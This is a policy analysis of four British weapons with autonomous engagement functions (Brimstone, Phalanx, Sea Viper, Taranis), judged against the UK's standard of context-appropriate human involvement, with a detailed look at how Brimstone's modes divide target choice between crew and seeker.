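# British weapons with autonomous engagement functions, judged against the UK standard of human involvement

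## The four weapons and the division of work between people and machines

Weapons with autonomous engagement functions can find and strike a target after a person has launched them or switched them on, without a further human decision about the particular object they hit. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to a parliamentary committee on AI in weapons, observed that British forces have operated air defence systems of this sort for decades. Since June 2022 British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Whether a weapon meets that requirement depends on which parts of an attack people carry out and which they leave to the machine. The four British systems examined here are the Brimstone missile, the Phalanx gun, the Sea Viper air defence system and the Taranis drone. All but Taranis are in service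 in late 2026.

### The four weapons

Brimstone is a guided missile that aircraft fire at tanks, other vehicles and small boats. MBDA builds it in England, chiefly for the Royal Air Force (RAF). Its designers first meant it for massed columns of armour and gave it a nose radar that needed no help after launch. Experience in Afghanistan led them to add a laser seeker, so that a person can mark the target with a beam. The newest version, Brimstone 3, has both kinds of guidance (Allison, 2026, *Brimstone 3 cleared for use on Protector drone*). Think Defence, a British reference site on military equipment, lists Brimstone on the Typhoon fighter and on Protector, a drone that crews fly remotely from RAF Waddington. Brimstone 3 is cleared only for Protector, a clearance the Ministry of Defence announced on 19 October 2026. Typhoon will not get it until 2027, according to a minister's answer in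 Parliament reported in Libertad Digital's *MBDA retrasa al año 2027 la integración del nuevo misil Brimstone 3* (2026).

Phalanx is a short-range, radar-controlled 20mm gun made by the American company Raytheon. It is a ship's second-to-last line of defence, firing at missiles and aircraft that have got past the longer-range defences and, more recently, at speedboats and jet skis. Official figures for its rate of fire differ. The Royal Navy's *Phalanx gun system receives 18m revamp* (2023) gives 3,000 rounds a minute, while the UK Ministry of Defence's *More Phalanx systems for Royal Navy* gives up to 4,500. In 2023 the gun was fitted to all the navy's capital ships, every Type 45 destroyer and many Royal Fleet Auxiliary support vessels. Britain has up to 41 of them and moves them between active ships and ships in refit, according to a think-tank count reported in Allison's *Britain urged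 to stockpile Phalanx guns for merchant ships* (2026).

Sea Viper is the main air defence system of the Type 45 destroyers. It consists of the Sampson radar, the computers and consoles the crew uses to follow the air picture and direct the fight, and the Aster missiles. It has been operational for more than a decade, and HMS Diamond has used it in combat in the Red Sea, as the UK Defence Journal's *Update given on British destroyer missile upgrade* recounts. The ministry has since allocated £405 million to improvements and spent £218.6 million of it, according to Naval Technology's *MoD has spent £218.6m of £405m on Sea Viper upgrades*. The improvements are meant to let the destroyers deal with ballistic missiles aimed at ships, which arrive much faster than drones.

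Taranis was an experimental combat drone. BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company, led its construction to show that British industry could produce an unmanned aircraft able to watch an area, mark targets and carry out strikes, all "under the control of a human operator" (BAE Systems, *Taranis*). It first flew on 10 August 2013, for 15 minutes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *First flight trials of Taranis aircraft* (2014) did not name the test range, but AIN's *BAE Systems Awaits UK Combat Air Strategy* (2018) placed the flights at Woomera in Australia and dated the last of them to 2015. No squadron ever received the aircraft. At its unveiling, the ministry promised in *New Taranis combat aircraft thunders into view* that any such system that entered service would stay under the control of crews on the ground at all times. BAE has since built a newer demonstrator, Brontanax, which the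 RAF intends to fly in 2027, according to Janes (2026).

### The steps of an attack

This section divides an attack into seven steps, which cover all four weapons. Either a person or a machine can carry out each step.

| Step | What happens | A person does it when | A machine does it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Something registers as present | a lookout sees a boat | a radar picks up an echo |
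| Identify | The object gets a class: tank, missile, airliner | an officer studies a camera picture | software compares speed or shape with stored values |
| Select | One object among those present becomes the target | a pilot lays a sight on one vehicle | a seeker accepts an object that fits |
| Decide | The use of force against it, now, is settled | a commander weighs the case and gives the order | a rule triggers whenever set conditions hold |
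| Fire | The weapon is released | someone presses the button | the system opens fire by itself |
| Guide | The weapon stays on its way to the target | a soldier holds a laser spot on it | the missile homes with its own radar |
| Stop | The attack ends or does not go ahead | an operator breaks off because a civilian has walked in | the gun ceases when the conditions no longer hold |

The division of work can differ between modes of the same weapon. Brimstone has two modes, according to the RAF description that Think Defence reproduces. In direct mode, the pilot selects the target through a sight on board. In indirect mode, the aircraft launches the missile when the targets and their position are out of its view, so the missile has to find the individual vehicle. The crew may still know a good deal about what lies ahead from other aircraft or troops on the ground, but it does not aim a sight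 at the object the missile will hit.

Breeze (2023), in *Written evidence submitted to UK Parliament Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee*, groups Phalanx with the American Patriot missile system as a weapon that has autonomous features but remains under a human operator, who either decides or authorises. She places both at the bottom of the five-step scale in the ministry's Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which runs from "human operated" through "operator assisted", "task autonomy" and "conditional autonomy" to "highly autonomous". Watts writes that once someone has put Phalanx into an automatic mode, it can find an incoming missile, follow it and open fire with nobody directly supervising. The two accounts need not contradict each other, because an operator decides whether the gun goes into automatic mode, and in that mode the gun does everything from detection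 to firing. A single label for the whole weapon does not show this division, so this section goes step by step.

A human in the "decide" row also guarantees little if a machine fills the "identify" row. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado. According to Breeze, the system misidentified the friendly aircraft as hostile, and the commanders relied on its data without question. The law of armed conflict requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Breeze worries that the person who is supposed to verify the target may see only what an algorithm has already filtered.

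### Starting the machine and staying in touch with it

A burglar alarm has most of the features that matter in these weapons. The householder sets it and goes out. Setting it is the *activation*, the human act after which the machine can respond by itself. Operators activate a Brimstone missile in its radar-only mode by launching it, and Phalanx by switching it to automatic.

The sensor in the hall cannot detect burglary, only a warm body moving across its field of view. That measurable pattern is its *target profile*. A weapon's profile may consist of a radar shape, a speed, a heading or some combination of these. Engineers or military staff usually fix it well before the day of the attack, so people who are nowhere near the attack do some of the human work in it. The householder wants to detect burglars, but a cat is also a warm moving body and can set off the alarm. Every target profile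 leaves some gap between what people intend to hit and what the machine can measure. The size of the gap depends on the surroundings as much as on the sensor, so the same alarm makes fewer mistakes in a house without a cat.

A weapon's *search area* is the stretch of ground, sea or sky in which it may look for and accept targets. A person can narrow it by distance or direction, or by excluding whole places, and commanders can do this for an entire operation. Breeze suggests that rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may use force, could keep AI-enabled weapons out of populated areas. The length of the search also matters, because people may enter the area after the weapon is activated, making the operator's knowledge of who is there less reliable over time.

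In the arrangements described so far, nobody has a say after activation. Two others give people one. With *approval*, often called having a human "in the loop", the alarm company would telephone the householder when a sensor trips and send a guard only if the answer is yes. With *supervision*, or a human "on the loop", it would send the guard unless someone typed in a code within thirty seconds. If the householder is asleep, confused or out of reach, the company sends no guard under approval but does send one under supervision.

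The Switchblade 300, which the British armed forces have ordered, is an example of approval. It is a small American drone that crashes into its target and explodes. According to its manufacturer, as cited by Watts, the operator must approve each strike and can also "wave off" an attack in progress, for instance if a civilian enters the area. The operator therefore performs the tasks in the "decide" and "stop" rows, while software helps to recognise and track the target.

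Approval and supervision both happen at the *point of attack*, the interval between the choice of a particular target and the use of force against it. In the alarm example, this runs from when the sensor trips to when the guard sets off. Activation comes earlier, when there may be no particular target yet. The length of the interval determines what a person can do in it. Half a minute is enough to look at a camera picture and type a code, but half a second is too short for either, even if the instructions require both. A fast missile closing on a ship leaves much less time than a truck parked on a road.

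### Homing on a chosen target and choosing among several

Almost all modern missiles steer themselves, but for most of them it is clear who chose the target. If a soldier holds a laser spot on one truck and the missile flies to the spot, the soldier selected the target and the missile only guided itself there. A useful test is whether anyone could have pointed to the specific object before launch.

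Other weapons fail the test by design. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, was one of the first loitering munitions, expendable drones that circle while they look for something to attack. It was designed to find and destroy enemy radars. Its users could say what kind of target it would hit, and roughly where, but not which one. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, as Watts quotes it, draws a similar line. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it, whereas a semi-autonomous one is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups".

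The wording about groups makes the line less sharp than it first looks. If a crew picks out a column of tanks and launches one missile at it, not minding which tank it hits, the machine chooses the tank, but a person has already chosen the column. The less a person knows about the members of the group, the more the case resembles the Harpy, and there is no fixed threshold between the two.

Outsiders often cannot tell what part an operator played in a given strike. In 2021 a United Nations panel wrote that Kargu-2 drones, made by the Turkish company STM and used in Libya, had been programmed to attack without a data link to their operators. STM disputes this. Watts and Ingvild Bode compiled catalogues of air defence systems and loitering munitions from press releases, official factsheets, technical reports and news coverage. Watts found that such material gives a general idea of what a weapon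 could do but rarely allows anyone to verify the operator's part in authorising a strike. The same caution applies to British weapons, since a manufacturer's brochure is evidence of a capability but only weak evidence of how crews use it.

### How much has the person decided?

If a person starts the weapon and the machine picks the object it hits, how much has the person decided?

In the earlier example, a crew fires one radar-guided missile at a column of ten tanks on an empty road. The crew does not choose which tank is hit, but it would have accepted any of the ten, so the missile's selection seems to settle little of importance. That selection might determine whether civilians die if a bus full of refugees were between the fourth and fifth tanks, or if the tanks turned off the road while the missile was in the air and a line of farm lorries came round the bend. The crew's act would be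 the same in each case, with the same button, search area and target profile.

On one view, the crew decided on the attack as a whole, choosing its purpose, place, time and the kind of object to attack, and accepted some uncertainty about the rest, as gunners do when they shell a position they cannot see. On another view, the crew decided only to start a process, and if the missile hits the bus, nobody decided to hit it. Someone can hold the first view and still think the crew launched recklessly, or hold the second and still blame the crew. The two views differ on whether deciding to attack a kind of object in a place amounts to deciding to attack each object of that kind that turns up there.

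Whether a weapon meets the UK standard depends partly on facts that can be checked for that weapon. These include how well its target profile distinguishes tanks from buses and lorries, how much the crew knows about the search area, how old that knowledge is when the weapon arrives, and whether anyone can still call off the attack after the weapon has selected a target.

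## Turning the UK standard into questions to ask of a weapon

In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a statement of how it would use AI, alongside a longer AI strategy. Most of the statement concerns the whole department, from back offices to the battlefield. One page of the main text and a one-page annex cover weapons, and the British standard for weapons that find their own targets rests on those two pages.

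In the main text, the ministry declines to rule out AI in weapons but requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". This could mean, for example, "some form of real-time human supervision" or control through "operational parameters", the limits that people set on a system before it acts. Because these are alternatives, a weapon can meet the standard even if nobody watches it attack. The ministry adds that constant live supervision may be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint" in some cases, such as when a ship is under attack from hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The ship's defences may have to detect the threat and open fire faster than a person could react.

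The annex deals with lethal autonomous weapon systems, the term diplomats use at the United Nations. The ministry says in the annex that it is unacceptable for a weapon to identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. It also opposes systems that lack such involvement "throughout their lifecycle", a phrase that could be read to include decisions made in design, testing and training.

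The UK standard accepts either live supervision or limits set beforehand. If only live supervision counted, Brimstone in radar-only mode would fail as soon as it left the aircraft, because nobody supervises a fire-and-forget missile. Phalanx in automatic mode would pass only if a sailor could follow a very short engagement and interrupt it. Because limits set beforehand also count, neither weapon fails merely for lack of a supervisor, and the judgement depends on how tight the limits were, who set them and what that person knew. The issue is less acute for Sea Viper and Taranis, because people at consoles are supposed to follow what those systems do.

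The hypersonic example shows that insisting on live supervision can leave a ship undefended. It does not show that any particular set of limits is good enough to replace the supervisor, because a gun can be too fast to supervise and still have inadequate limits.

### What "context" covers, and why there is no minimum

In 2022 the ministry said little about context beyond promising to consider the degree of autonomy and the type of control case by case. The government gave more detail after a House of Lords select committee published its report on AI in weapons, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) lists five contextual factors: the purpose of use, the physical and digital surroundings, the nature of the threat, the risks in the system's own behaviour and the regulatory environment. It adds that an engagement at sea,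 or a high-speed defensive air system, "might warrant a greater degree of autonomous functioning" than a complex urban area would.

This comparison mixes two considerations, how fast the threat is and how few bystanders are nearby. Far out at sea, threats are fast and bystanders are few, so both considerations favour relying on the machine. Near a busy air route or a fishing fleet, threats are just as fast, but the machine has more ways to make a mistake. Ministers did not say in their reply which consideration should prevail in that case.

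They also set no minimum degree of human control below which any weapon fails. The ministry had given one reason in 2022, using a comparison with electricity. People who plan a major electrical system start from what they want it to achieve and deal with safety through design, manufacture and use. They do not begin by asking whether the presence of electricity makes the project acceptable. On this view, limits that the ministry imposed on itself at the planning stage would be arbitrary and soon out of date.

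In their 2024 reply, ministers also gave a diplomatic reason for refusing the Lords' request for working definitions of fully and partially autonomous weapons. They argued that campaigners tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems. In their view, a definition would also describe what a machine could do and ignore the controls on it, so a ban might cover a system whose users had prevented it from acting autonomously at all. Meanwhile, they said, adversaries would continue developing whatever systems they chose.

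That argument works better against a definition than against a minimum. A minimum would apply to how a weapon is used, so it would not affect a navy that never used the autonomous mode. It might require, for instance, that somebody look at the search area within a stated time before launch. The worry that a minimum would become outdated is stronger, since a figure that suits the missiles of 2022 may not suit those of 2030. But the ministry has undertaken to review its detailed AI rules at least every two years, and could change the figure then.

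The Lords did not give a number either, and called context-appropriate control difficult to define. They thought anyone setting a minimum would have to weigh the system's complexity and transparency, the operator's training, and when, where and for how long the system was used.

### Guidance since 2022

Three months after the policy appeared, a parliamentarian asked the ministry how it would explain the phrase to officials and officers, who needed guidance on which weapons, practices and uses were acceptable. According to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Baroness Goldie replied for the ministry on 20 September that officials and military colleagues were still exploring how to deliver the policy, and that their work would include "further elaboration" of the concept. For particular weapons, she pointed to weapon reviews, which serving military lawyers carry out and which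 inform the instructions for using each system.

So the standard was still to be elaborated, and the detail was in papers written for each weapon. A weapon review also determines only whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances, which is a narrower question than the standard raises. In 2022 the ministry had said that it would determine the necessary human involvement "similarly systematically", which suggests a further decision alongside the legal one.

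The Lords committee wanted firmer wording. *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), a commentary from the campaign group Drone Wars UK, places the committee's members at the core of the political and security establishment. The committee called for human control at every stage from design to deployment, especially in selecting and attacking targets, and for operators trained well enough to override the machine where necessary. Ministers agreed with most of this. On training, they added only that an operator is unlikely to need the technical knowledge of a software engineer. Their agreement on training did not amount to a rule that every weapon must allow an override.

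Ministers also explained "human involvement" as the many points at which qualified people "exercise judgement to influence, direct or limit" a system and its effects. These range from policy and testing, through targeting and the setting of parameters, to investigations afterwards. Every weapon has had designers, testers and trainers, and their work matters a great deal, but if it were enough to meet the standard, hardly any weapon could fail. The Lords' emphasis on selecting and attacking targets is the better guide.

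When the House of Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, the government's spokesman promised that the ministry would "always have context-appropriate human involvement and, therefore, meaningful human control", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). The "therefore" could mean that context-appropriate involvement automatically brings meaningful control, in which case nobody could ever show that a weapon has the involvement but lacks the control. It could also mean that the involvement must be of a kind that produces control, in which case someone judging a weapon can ask whether it did.

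The ministry's AI rules favour the stricter sense. A footnote in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (Joint Service Publication 936, or JSP 936), which the ministry issued in November 2024, calls for human involvement "which achieves meaningful human control over the operation and effects" of an autonomous system.

JSP 936 also requires staff to produce documents that would help someone assess a weapon. For every agreed use of a system, they must set out where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible, and review this if the use changes. They must analyse which functions fall to people and which to the machine, in all modes. They must have measures to limit the system's behaviour, and the ministry mentions limits on place, time and function. AI with "kinetic effects", meaning it applies physical force, gets special attention. The most serious ethical risks go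 to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers.

Most of this came too late for the four weapons. Taranis had stopped flying by 2015, and the other three were in service well before 2024. Staff "should" align older AI still in use with the rules as far as possible, but the ministry uses "should" for good practice and "must" for obligations. It is also doubtful how much of the software in these weapons counts as AI, because the ministry separates autonomous systems from automated ones, which only perform pre-programmed actions. A written account of human involvement may therefore not exist for, say, Brimstone. The ministry describes the rules as an aiming point, and the public cannot read their second part, which holds the ethical risk toolkit, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page on a training site that the ministry's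 research laboratory helped to create.

The 2022 requirement is broader. It covers "weapons which identify, select and attack targets" and does not mention AI, although the document it appears in is about AI. It can therefore fairly be applied to older weapons, and the rest of this reference applies it that way.

The most detailed account of what control consists of comes from the same laboratory, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, report research that the ministry sponsored, and they state that it does not represent ministry policy. They draw on NATO work that divides human control into six dimensions. A person has control to the degree that he or she

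- is free to choose among the possible courses of action;
- can change what the system does, either live or through bounds set in advance;
- has time to take in the information, decide and act;
- understands the situation;
- understands the state of the system and the reasons for its recommendations;
- can predict how the system will behave in different circumstances.

The dimensions vary independently. A sailor with a stop button can change the system's behaviour without understanding the situation or knowing what the radar has locked on to. Boardman and McNeish call the worst case "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy policy and that person has too little time, understanding or power to affect what happens.

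They agree with the ministry that live supervision is sometimes impossible. An enemy may cut communications, there may be too many machines to watch, or a ship's last-ditch defences may have to respond too quickly. Control in advance may then be the only kind available. But they require whoever exercises it to have allowed for the moral, ethical and legal contingencies, a condition the ministry did not spell out in 2022. In the example of the tanks on the road, somebody must have considered the refugee bus before the launch and done something about it, such as shortening the search or waiting for a fresh look at the road.

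Boardman and McNeish also give sample engineering requirements. For example, a system must allow "sufficient time" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act. It must also supply enough information to foresee the likely situation during any period when it will act unsupervised. They mark "sufficient" as a placeholder for each project to replace with something measurable. A threshold for each weapon therefore looks workable, even if a single threshold for all weapons does not.

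### Five questions

These five questions are original to this reference, and no official body has endorsed them as a test. They restate what the ministry, the Lords and the Dstl researchers have asked for in a form that can be checked against evidence.

1. Who chose the target, or the class of target, and what did that person know?
2. What limits of area, time and target type did people set?
3. What does the machine decide after activation?
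4. Can a person stop it, and in how many seconds?
5. Who answers for the result?

Anyone judging a weapon should ask these questions about one mode in one kind of use, because the answers will differ between, for instance, Brimstone's laser and radar-only modes.

**Choice and knowledge.** The person who chose the target may have picked out one vehicle or a class of vehicles in a place. UK policy accepts either in principle. How sound the choice was depends on what the person knew and how recent that knowledge was. A crew learns more about a road from a drone picture taken two minutes before launch than from a report from that morning. Sensor recordings, the attack order and the time of the last look at the area would all help to establish what the person knew and when. The usual mistake is to credit a person with knowledge when they had only the machine's output. In the Tornado case, for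 example, the Patriot commanders had only the system's output to go on.

**Limits.** This question makes the "operational parameters" of 2022 more specific. A real limit is one that somebody chose and that excluded something. Fuel bounds every missile's search even if nobody considered it, so it is not by itself a real limit. A boundary drawn around half a province is a limit, though a poor one. A manufacturer's list of the limits a weapon can accept does not show which ones a crew set in a given attack. For target type, the best evidence is a record of tests with objects that were not targets. The choice of those objects matters as much as the score, because a missile that ignores motorcycles may still accept a bus as a target.

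**Which choices does the weapon make itself?** The analysis of functions that the UK Ministry of Defence now requires for AI would answer this directly. Without it, an assessor can use operating manuals, technical descriptions and trials in which several objects were in view at once. The answer should state plainly what the weapon does in one mode, for instance that it chooses one vehicle among those that fit its target profile and decides when to strike. The label "automated" should not reassure the assessor, since a gun that only follows fixed rules can still choose its target.

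**Stopping it.** After the machine's choice becomes visible, a person must have enough time to notice it, understand it and act before force is used. If a console shows the target four seconds before a gun fires, and a trained sailor needs six to recognise a mistake and press the button, the sailor cannot prevent the first burst but may prevent the second. Timed trials with ordinary crews would measure both times, and logs of broken-off attacks would show whether anyone has ever stopped one in time. Short trials with alert volunteers will make the system look better than it would in service. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) cites research linking boredom and low engagement to wandering minds, withdrawal of effort and failures to notice things, all of which are likely on a long quiet watch.

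A weapon can still meet the standard if the answer to this question is "no", because the ministry accepts control through limits. Control then depends entirely on those limits and the knowledge behind them.

**Responsibility.** In 2022 the ministry ruled out any deployment or use without clear lines of responsibility and accountability. It also required the duty holder, the person formally answerable for the risk, to be satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to that risk. Good evidence would include the chain of command, the rules of engagement, the instructions for use and any investigation report after something went wrong. This is the easiest of the five questions to answer, because someone in an armed force is always responsible on paper. Boardman and McNeish borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine they could hardly influence.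 Since 2024 each major organisation in the ministry has also appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, as UK Defence Journal reported, but that officer oversees compliance with the AI principles and does not command the attack.

The answers have to be read together. There may be a good case for an automatic gun that nobody can interrupt if the ship is alone in open ocean and the gun fires only at objects approaching at missile speed. A missile fails any serious reading of the standard if it is sent into a wide area on information hours old, cannot be recalled, and has a target profile that farm lorries also fit. In cases between these, an outsider will often have to answer "unknown" to a question, and should not change that to a pass because the ministry seems trustworthy or to a fail because it keeps secrets.

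"Human in the loop" is the phrase most likely to mislead someone who judges a weapon from press releases. Strictly, it means that a person approves each shot, but a press officer could equally use it for someone who switches on the automatic mode or who could in theory intervene. It should be read in the strict sense only when the release says who approves, what that person sees and what happens if they do nothing. Ministers' words need the same care. Asked to agree that weapons should always be under "direct human control", the defence minister James Cartlidge replied, according to Forces News, that there must be context-appropriate human involvement, which is not the same commitment.

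### Whether any weapon could fail

In 2022, members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign thought the standard was too loose to exclude anything. In *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, published on the site of the campaign group Article 36, they credited the ministry with accepting that there is a line, and that ethics as well as law is relevant to where it falls. But they said the ministry had not indicated how to assess involvement, so the phrase "could mean almost anything" and the public was left to trust the military's judgement. The ministry had not mentioned human control over how long a system operates and over what area, or human understanding of the target profile, including what might trigger it by mistake. Nor had it said whether a machine may identify people and fire on them automatically.

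The ministry also wrote its policy on autonomous weapons without its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which included outside experts and had helped to draft the general ethical principles. Richard Moyes, managing director of Article 36, was on the panel at the time.

Some of these gaps have since narrowed. JSP 936 names limits of place and time, though only as forms that constraints "may" take, and its published part has no specific rule about people as targets. It also gives critics new grounds for their central complaint. The ministry offers no list of systems that comply or fail, because it thinks compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepts that some concept might prove impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it "much more likely" that a team could make the concept acceptable by following the rules.

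There is a good argument for judging how a weapon is used rather than the model itself. The same missile can be well controlled over an empty desert and badly controlled over a town, so a rule that cleared or banned the model would get one of those cases wrong. Flexibility also matters to people who expect to face less scrupulous opponents. Lord Houghton, who sat on the Lords committee, called the preservation of human agency perhaps its most important finding, but said in the same speech that "we would be mad not to proceed" with ways of exploiting autonomy (text on Parallel Parliament). The rules also have some force, since JSP 936 requires staff to take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until officials at the right level have reviewed it.

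A standard that requires human involvement to achieve control rules out the missile with stale information, a loose profile and no recall, so the critics overstate their case if they mean that the standard excludes nothing in principle. They are right that an outsider cannot predict the ministry's verdict on a less extreme case, because the ministry sets the threshold, holds most of the evidence and decides whether a weapon passes. A published example of a weapon or mode that the ministry refused or restricted for lack of human involvement, with reasons, would do more to answer the critics than another definition, but neither the 2022 statement nor JSP 936 contains such an example.

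Without such examples, practice may end up setting the threshold. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, describes social norms as understandings of appropriateness that are often implicit and unwritten and typically not discussed in public. They still shape what states regard as appropriate in military AI. If she is right, British crews' years of practice with weapons such as Phalanx may already have helped to settle how much involvement counts as appropriate.

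## Brimstone: what the crew decides and what the seeker decides

An aircraft crew picks a Brimstone missile's mode before launch. The manufacturer's datasheet, MBDA's *Brimstone* (2023), lists three modes: laser guidance alone, laser and radar together, and a fire-and-forget mode for hitting several targets at once, which uses radar alone. A person chooses the object the missile hits when the laser is in use, but in radar-only mode may have chosen only the kind of object and the place.

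### Marking a target with a laser

In laser-only mode, the missile homes on laser light reflected from the marked target. MBDA offers this mode for stationary targets with little or no radar echo. The missile works with any laser designator built to the relevant NATO standard, so a soldier on the ground with a clear view can mark the target for the aircraft. In that case the soldier carries out the "select" step and the crew the "fire" step, and the crew has to trust what the soldier sees.

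The laser also lets an operator redirect the missile after launch. The missile follows the laser spot, so an operator who sees a child walk up to the target can move the spot onto empty ground. This stops working in the last moments of flight, when the missile no longer has time to turn. MBDA doesn't publish how long before impact that happens.

It is hard to keep a laser spot on a pickup weaving through traffic. For fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings, MBDA offers laser and radar guidance together. According to CSIS, an American think tank, Brimstone can switch between the two seekers while following a target. In a test in October 2013, it picked up a vehicle moving at 70 mph by laser, then switched to radar for the last part of the flight.

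In this mode a person still chooses the vehicle, and the radar only has to track it. Tracking is easier than finding a target, but it can be difficult on a busy road. If the chosen vehicle draws level with a van just as the radar takes over, the missile might follow the van. The operator could see this happen on a screen, but there is no public information on whether the laser could then take over guidance again. In trials from a Reaper drone between December 2013 and January 2014, the missile made nine direct hits, one of them on a target moving at 113 km/h. These results are encouraging, but CSIS does not report how much other traffic was nearby.

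### What people load before a radar-only attack

The most detailed public description of the radar-only mode comes from an RAF squadron leader who briefed an American defence audience a year after the missile entered service. Mulholland (2006), in *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, lists the data that the missile needs before launch:

- the position of the target, as latitude, longitude and altitude;
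- the distance at which the missile starts to search;
- the distance at which it stops searching;
- the distance at which it destroys itself;
- the attack mode, which can be a point, a column or an area.

People can also limit where a missile searches. A 2007 RAF handbook, which Marsh (2014) quotes in *Defining the Scope of Autonomy*, describes missiles that accept targets only inside a designated box. A missile can also wait to search until it reaches a given point, so that it passes safely over friendly troops.

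The target profile is not on the list because the missile already has it in memory. Mulholland also describes manual entry of the data as a future feature, so it is unclear how much a crew in 2006 could change in the cockpit and how much was set during mission planning. If the values were set during planning, the person whose knowledge matters for the first of the five questions was at a planning desk, perhaps hours before take-off. The RAF has since introduced newer versions of the missile and may have changed this arrangement.

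### From launch to impact

After launch, the missile drops to about 300 metres above the ground, according to *The Who, What, Where and When of Radar Targeting* (Alabaster and Lewis, 2005). The radar switches on at once because the missile uses it to follow the terrain. Alabaster and Lewis were radar specialists at Cranfield University, and some of their figures are estimates.

At the start-search distance, the missile begins to look for targets. Its radar works at 94 GHz, a frequency high enough to show a vehicle's shape, and rain, smoke and dust affect it little. According to Defense Media Network, the beam is one degree wide, or about 35 metres across at a distance of 2 km. Mulholland compares the radar to a push-broom. It covers a band of ground across the line of flight, and the missile's motion carries the band forward, so the missile searches a strip of ground from one end to the other.

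The seeker compares each echo with a stored signature. In the RAF's description, the missile rejects echoes that do not match, "such as cars, buses, buildings", and continues until it finds a valid target. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Lethal autonomous weapons* (2016), a trade magazine article, the computer instead selects the highest-priority target in the seeker's field of view. If a tank and a troop carrier were both in the beam, the missile could select whichever it matched first on the RAF's account, but would select the one ranked higher on a preset list on the magazine's. Neither the RAF nor MBDA has published such a list, so an outsider cannot say which vehicle in a mixed group the missile would prefer.

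When the crew fires several missiles, the attack mode determines how they divide the targets. In a point attack, all of them search the same area. In a column attack, the crew fires three or six, and each missile attacks a different vehicle in the line, depending on the release order. In an area attack, the crew fires between three and twelve, and each missile searches its own area, based on the target position and the release order.

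The crew therefore decides how many missiles go into an area and how they divide it, but not which vehicle each one hits. Suppose a drone has shown that the third vehicle in a column is an air defence launcher, and the crew expects the missile assigned to the third place to destroy it. If a tank overtakes the launcher while the missile is in flight, the missile hits the tank. This matters little, since the crew wanted to destroy both. The division matters more when there are fewer targets than missiles. If twelve missiles search an area that holds five tanks, some will probably have no tank in their own patch and will keep comparing echoes until they reach the end of it.

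If the missile has found no match by the stop-search distance, it stops searching. It then destroys itself at the self-destruct distance, which lies beyond the search area on Mulholland's diagram. This prevents it from flying on and hitting something at random, but it also means someone has chosen where a 50 kg missile will come down if the search fails. A careful crew would want to know who is under that point as well as who is in the search area.

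A pilot can also use the radar alone against a visible vehicle by designating it with the aircraft's sight before release. Whether the missile hits that vehicle probably depends on the launch distance. Alabaster and Lewis estimated that the seeker could detect a tank from about 2 km. A missile launched from farther away would leave the aircraft with the vehicle's position but no lock on it, and would accept any object near that position that fitted the target profile. This makes no difference against a lone tank, but if several are parked close together, the missile may hit a different one from the one the pilot picked.

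### An illustration: 44 seconds of flight

These figures are illustrative and assume a launch from 20 km at a steady speed of 450 metres per second, roughly the missile's maximum. Army Technology notes that the rocket motor burns only briefly, so a real missile would slow down and take somewhat longer.

At 450 metres per second, the missile covers 20 km in about 44 seconds. A lorry travelling at 60 km/h covers about 740 metres in that time, so it can be outside the search area at launch and inside it when the missile arrives. A crew that wants no civilian lorries in the area also has to know what is on the roads within about 740 metres of it.

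The crew's information about the area usually dates from before the launch. The table adds the missile's flight time to the age of the crew's last observation.

| Last look at the area | Age of the picture when the missile arrives | Distance a lorry can cover |
|---|---|---|
| at the moment of launch | 44 seconds | 0.7 km |
| 2 minutes before launch | 2 minutes 44 seconds | 2.7 km |
| 10 minutes before launch | 10 minutes 44 seconds | 10.7 km |
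| 1 hour before launch | 1 hour 44 seconds | about 61 km |

Beyond the first row, the flight adds little to the uncertainty. If a crew launches on a ten-minute-old picture, the picture's age adds much more uncertainty than the 44-second flight, and a fresh look just before launch would help more than a faster missile. Flight time matters more as range grows. CSIS gives a range of 40 to 60 km for Brimstone 2, which entered service in 2016. At 60 km the flight takes about 133 seconds, and the lorry covers 2.2 km. According to Janes, Brimstone 3 has a battery that lasts 30 per cent longer and a maximum range more than 20 per cent greater, although the ministry has not disclosed the actual figures.

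The targets also move. A column of tanks driving at 30 km/h covers about 370 metres during the 44 seconds, so the crew has to make the search area long enough to allow for that. A longer area also takes in more of whatever else is on the road. This doesn't matter in an empty desert, but on a main road near a town the crew has to weigh the risk that the tanks may have left a short area against the risk that buses may have entered a longer one.

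If Brimstone's radar detects a tank at 2 km, about four seconds remain before impact. Until that detection, there is no particular vehicle for a person to object to. *Stop Saying "AI"*, a February 2026 paper, gives Brimstone as an example of a weapon with limited or "last mile" autonomous engagement. "Last mile" fits the 2 km distance well, since that is about a mile and a quarter, but it fits less well if the search area is long. In a search area 5 km long, the missile could spend up to 11 seconds accepting or rejecting objects before it settled on one.

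As far as the public record shows, nobody can intervene in those four seconds. Mulholland listed a data link among future improvements in 2006, and MBDA mentions none in its 2017 and 2023 datasheets. A link would not help much, because a person would have to notice the seeker's choice, check it and send an order in that time.

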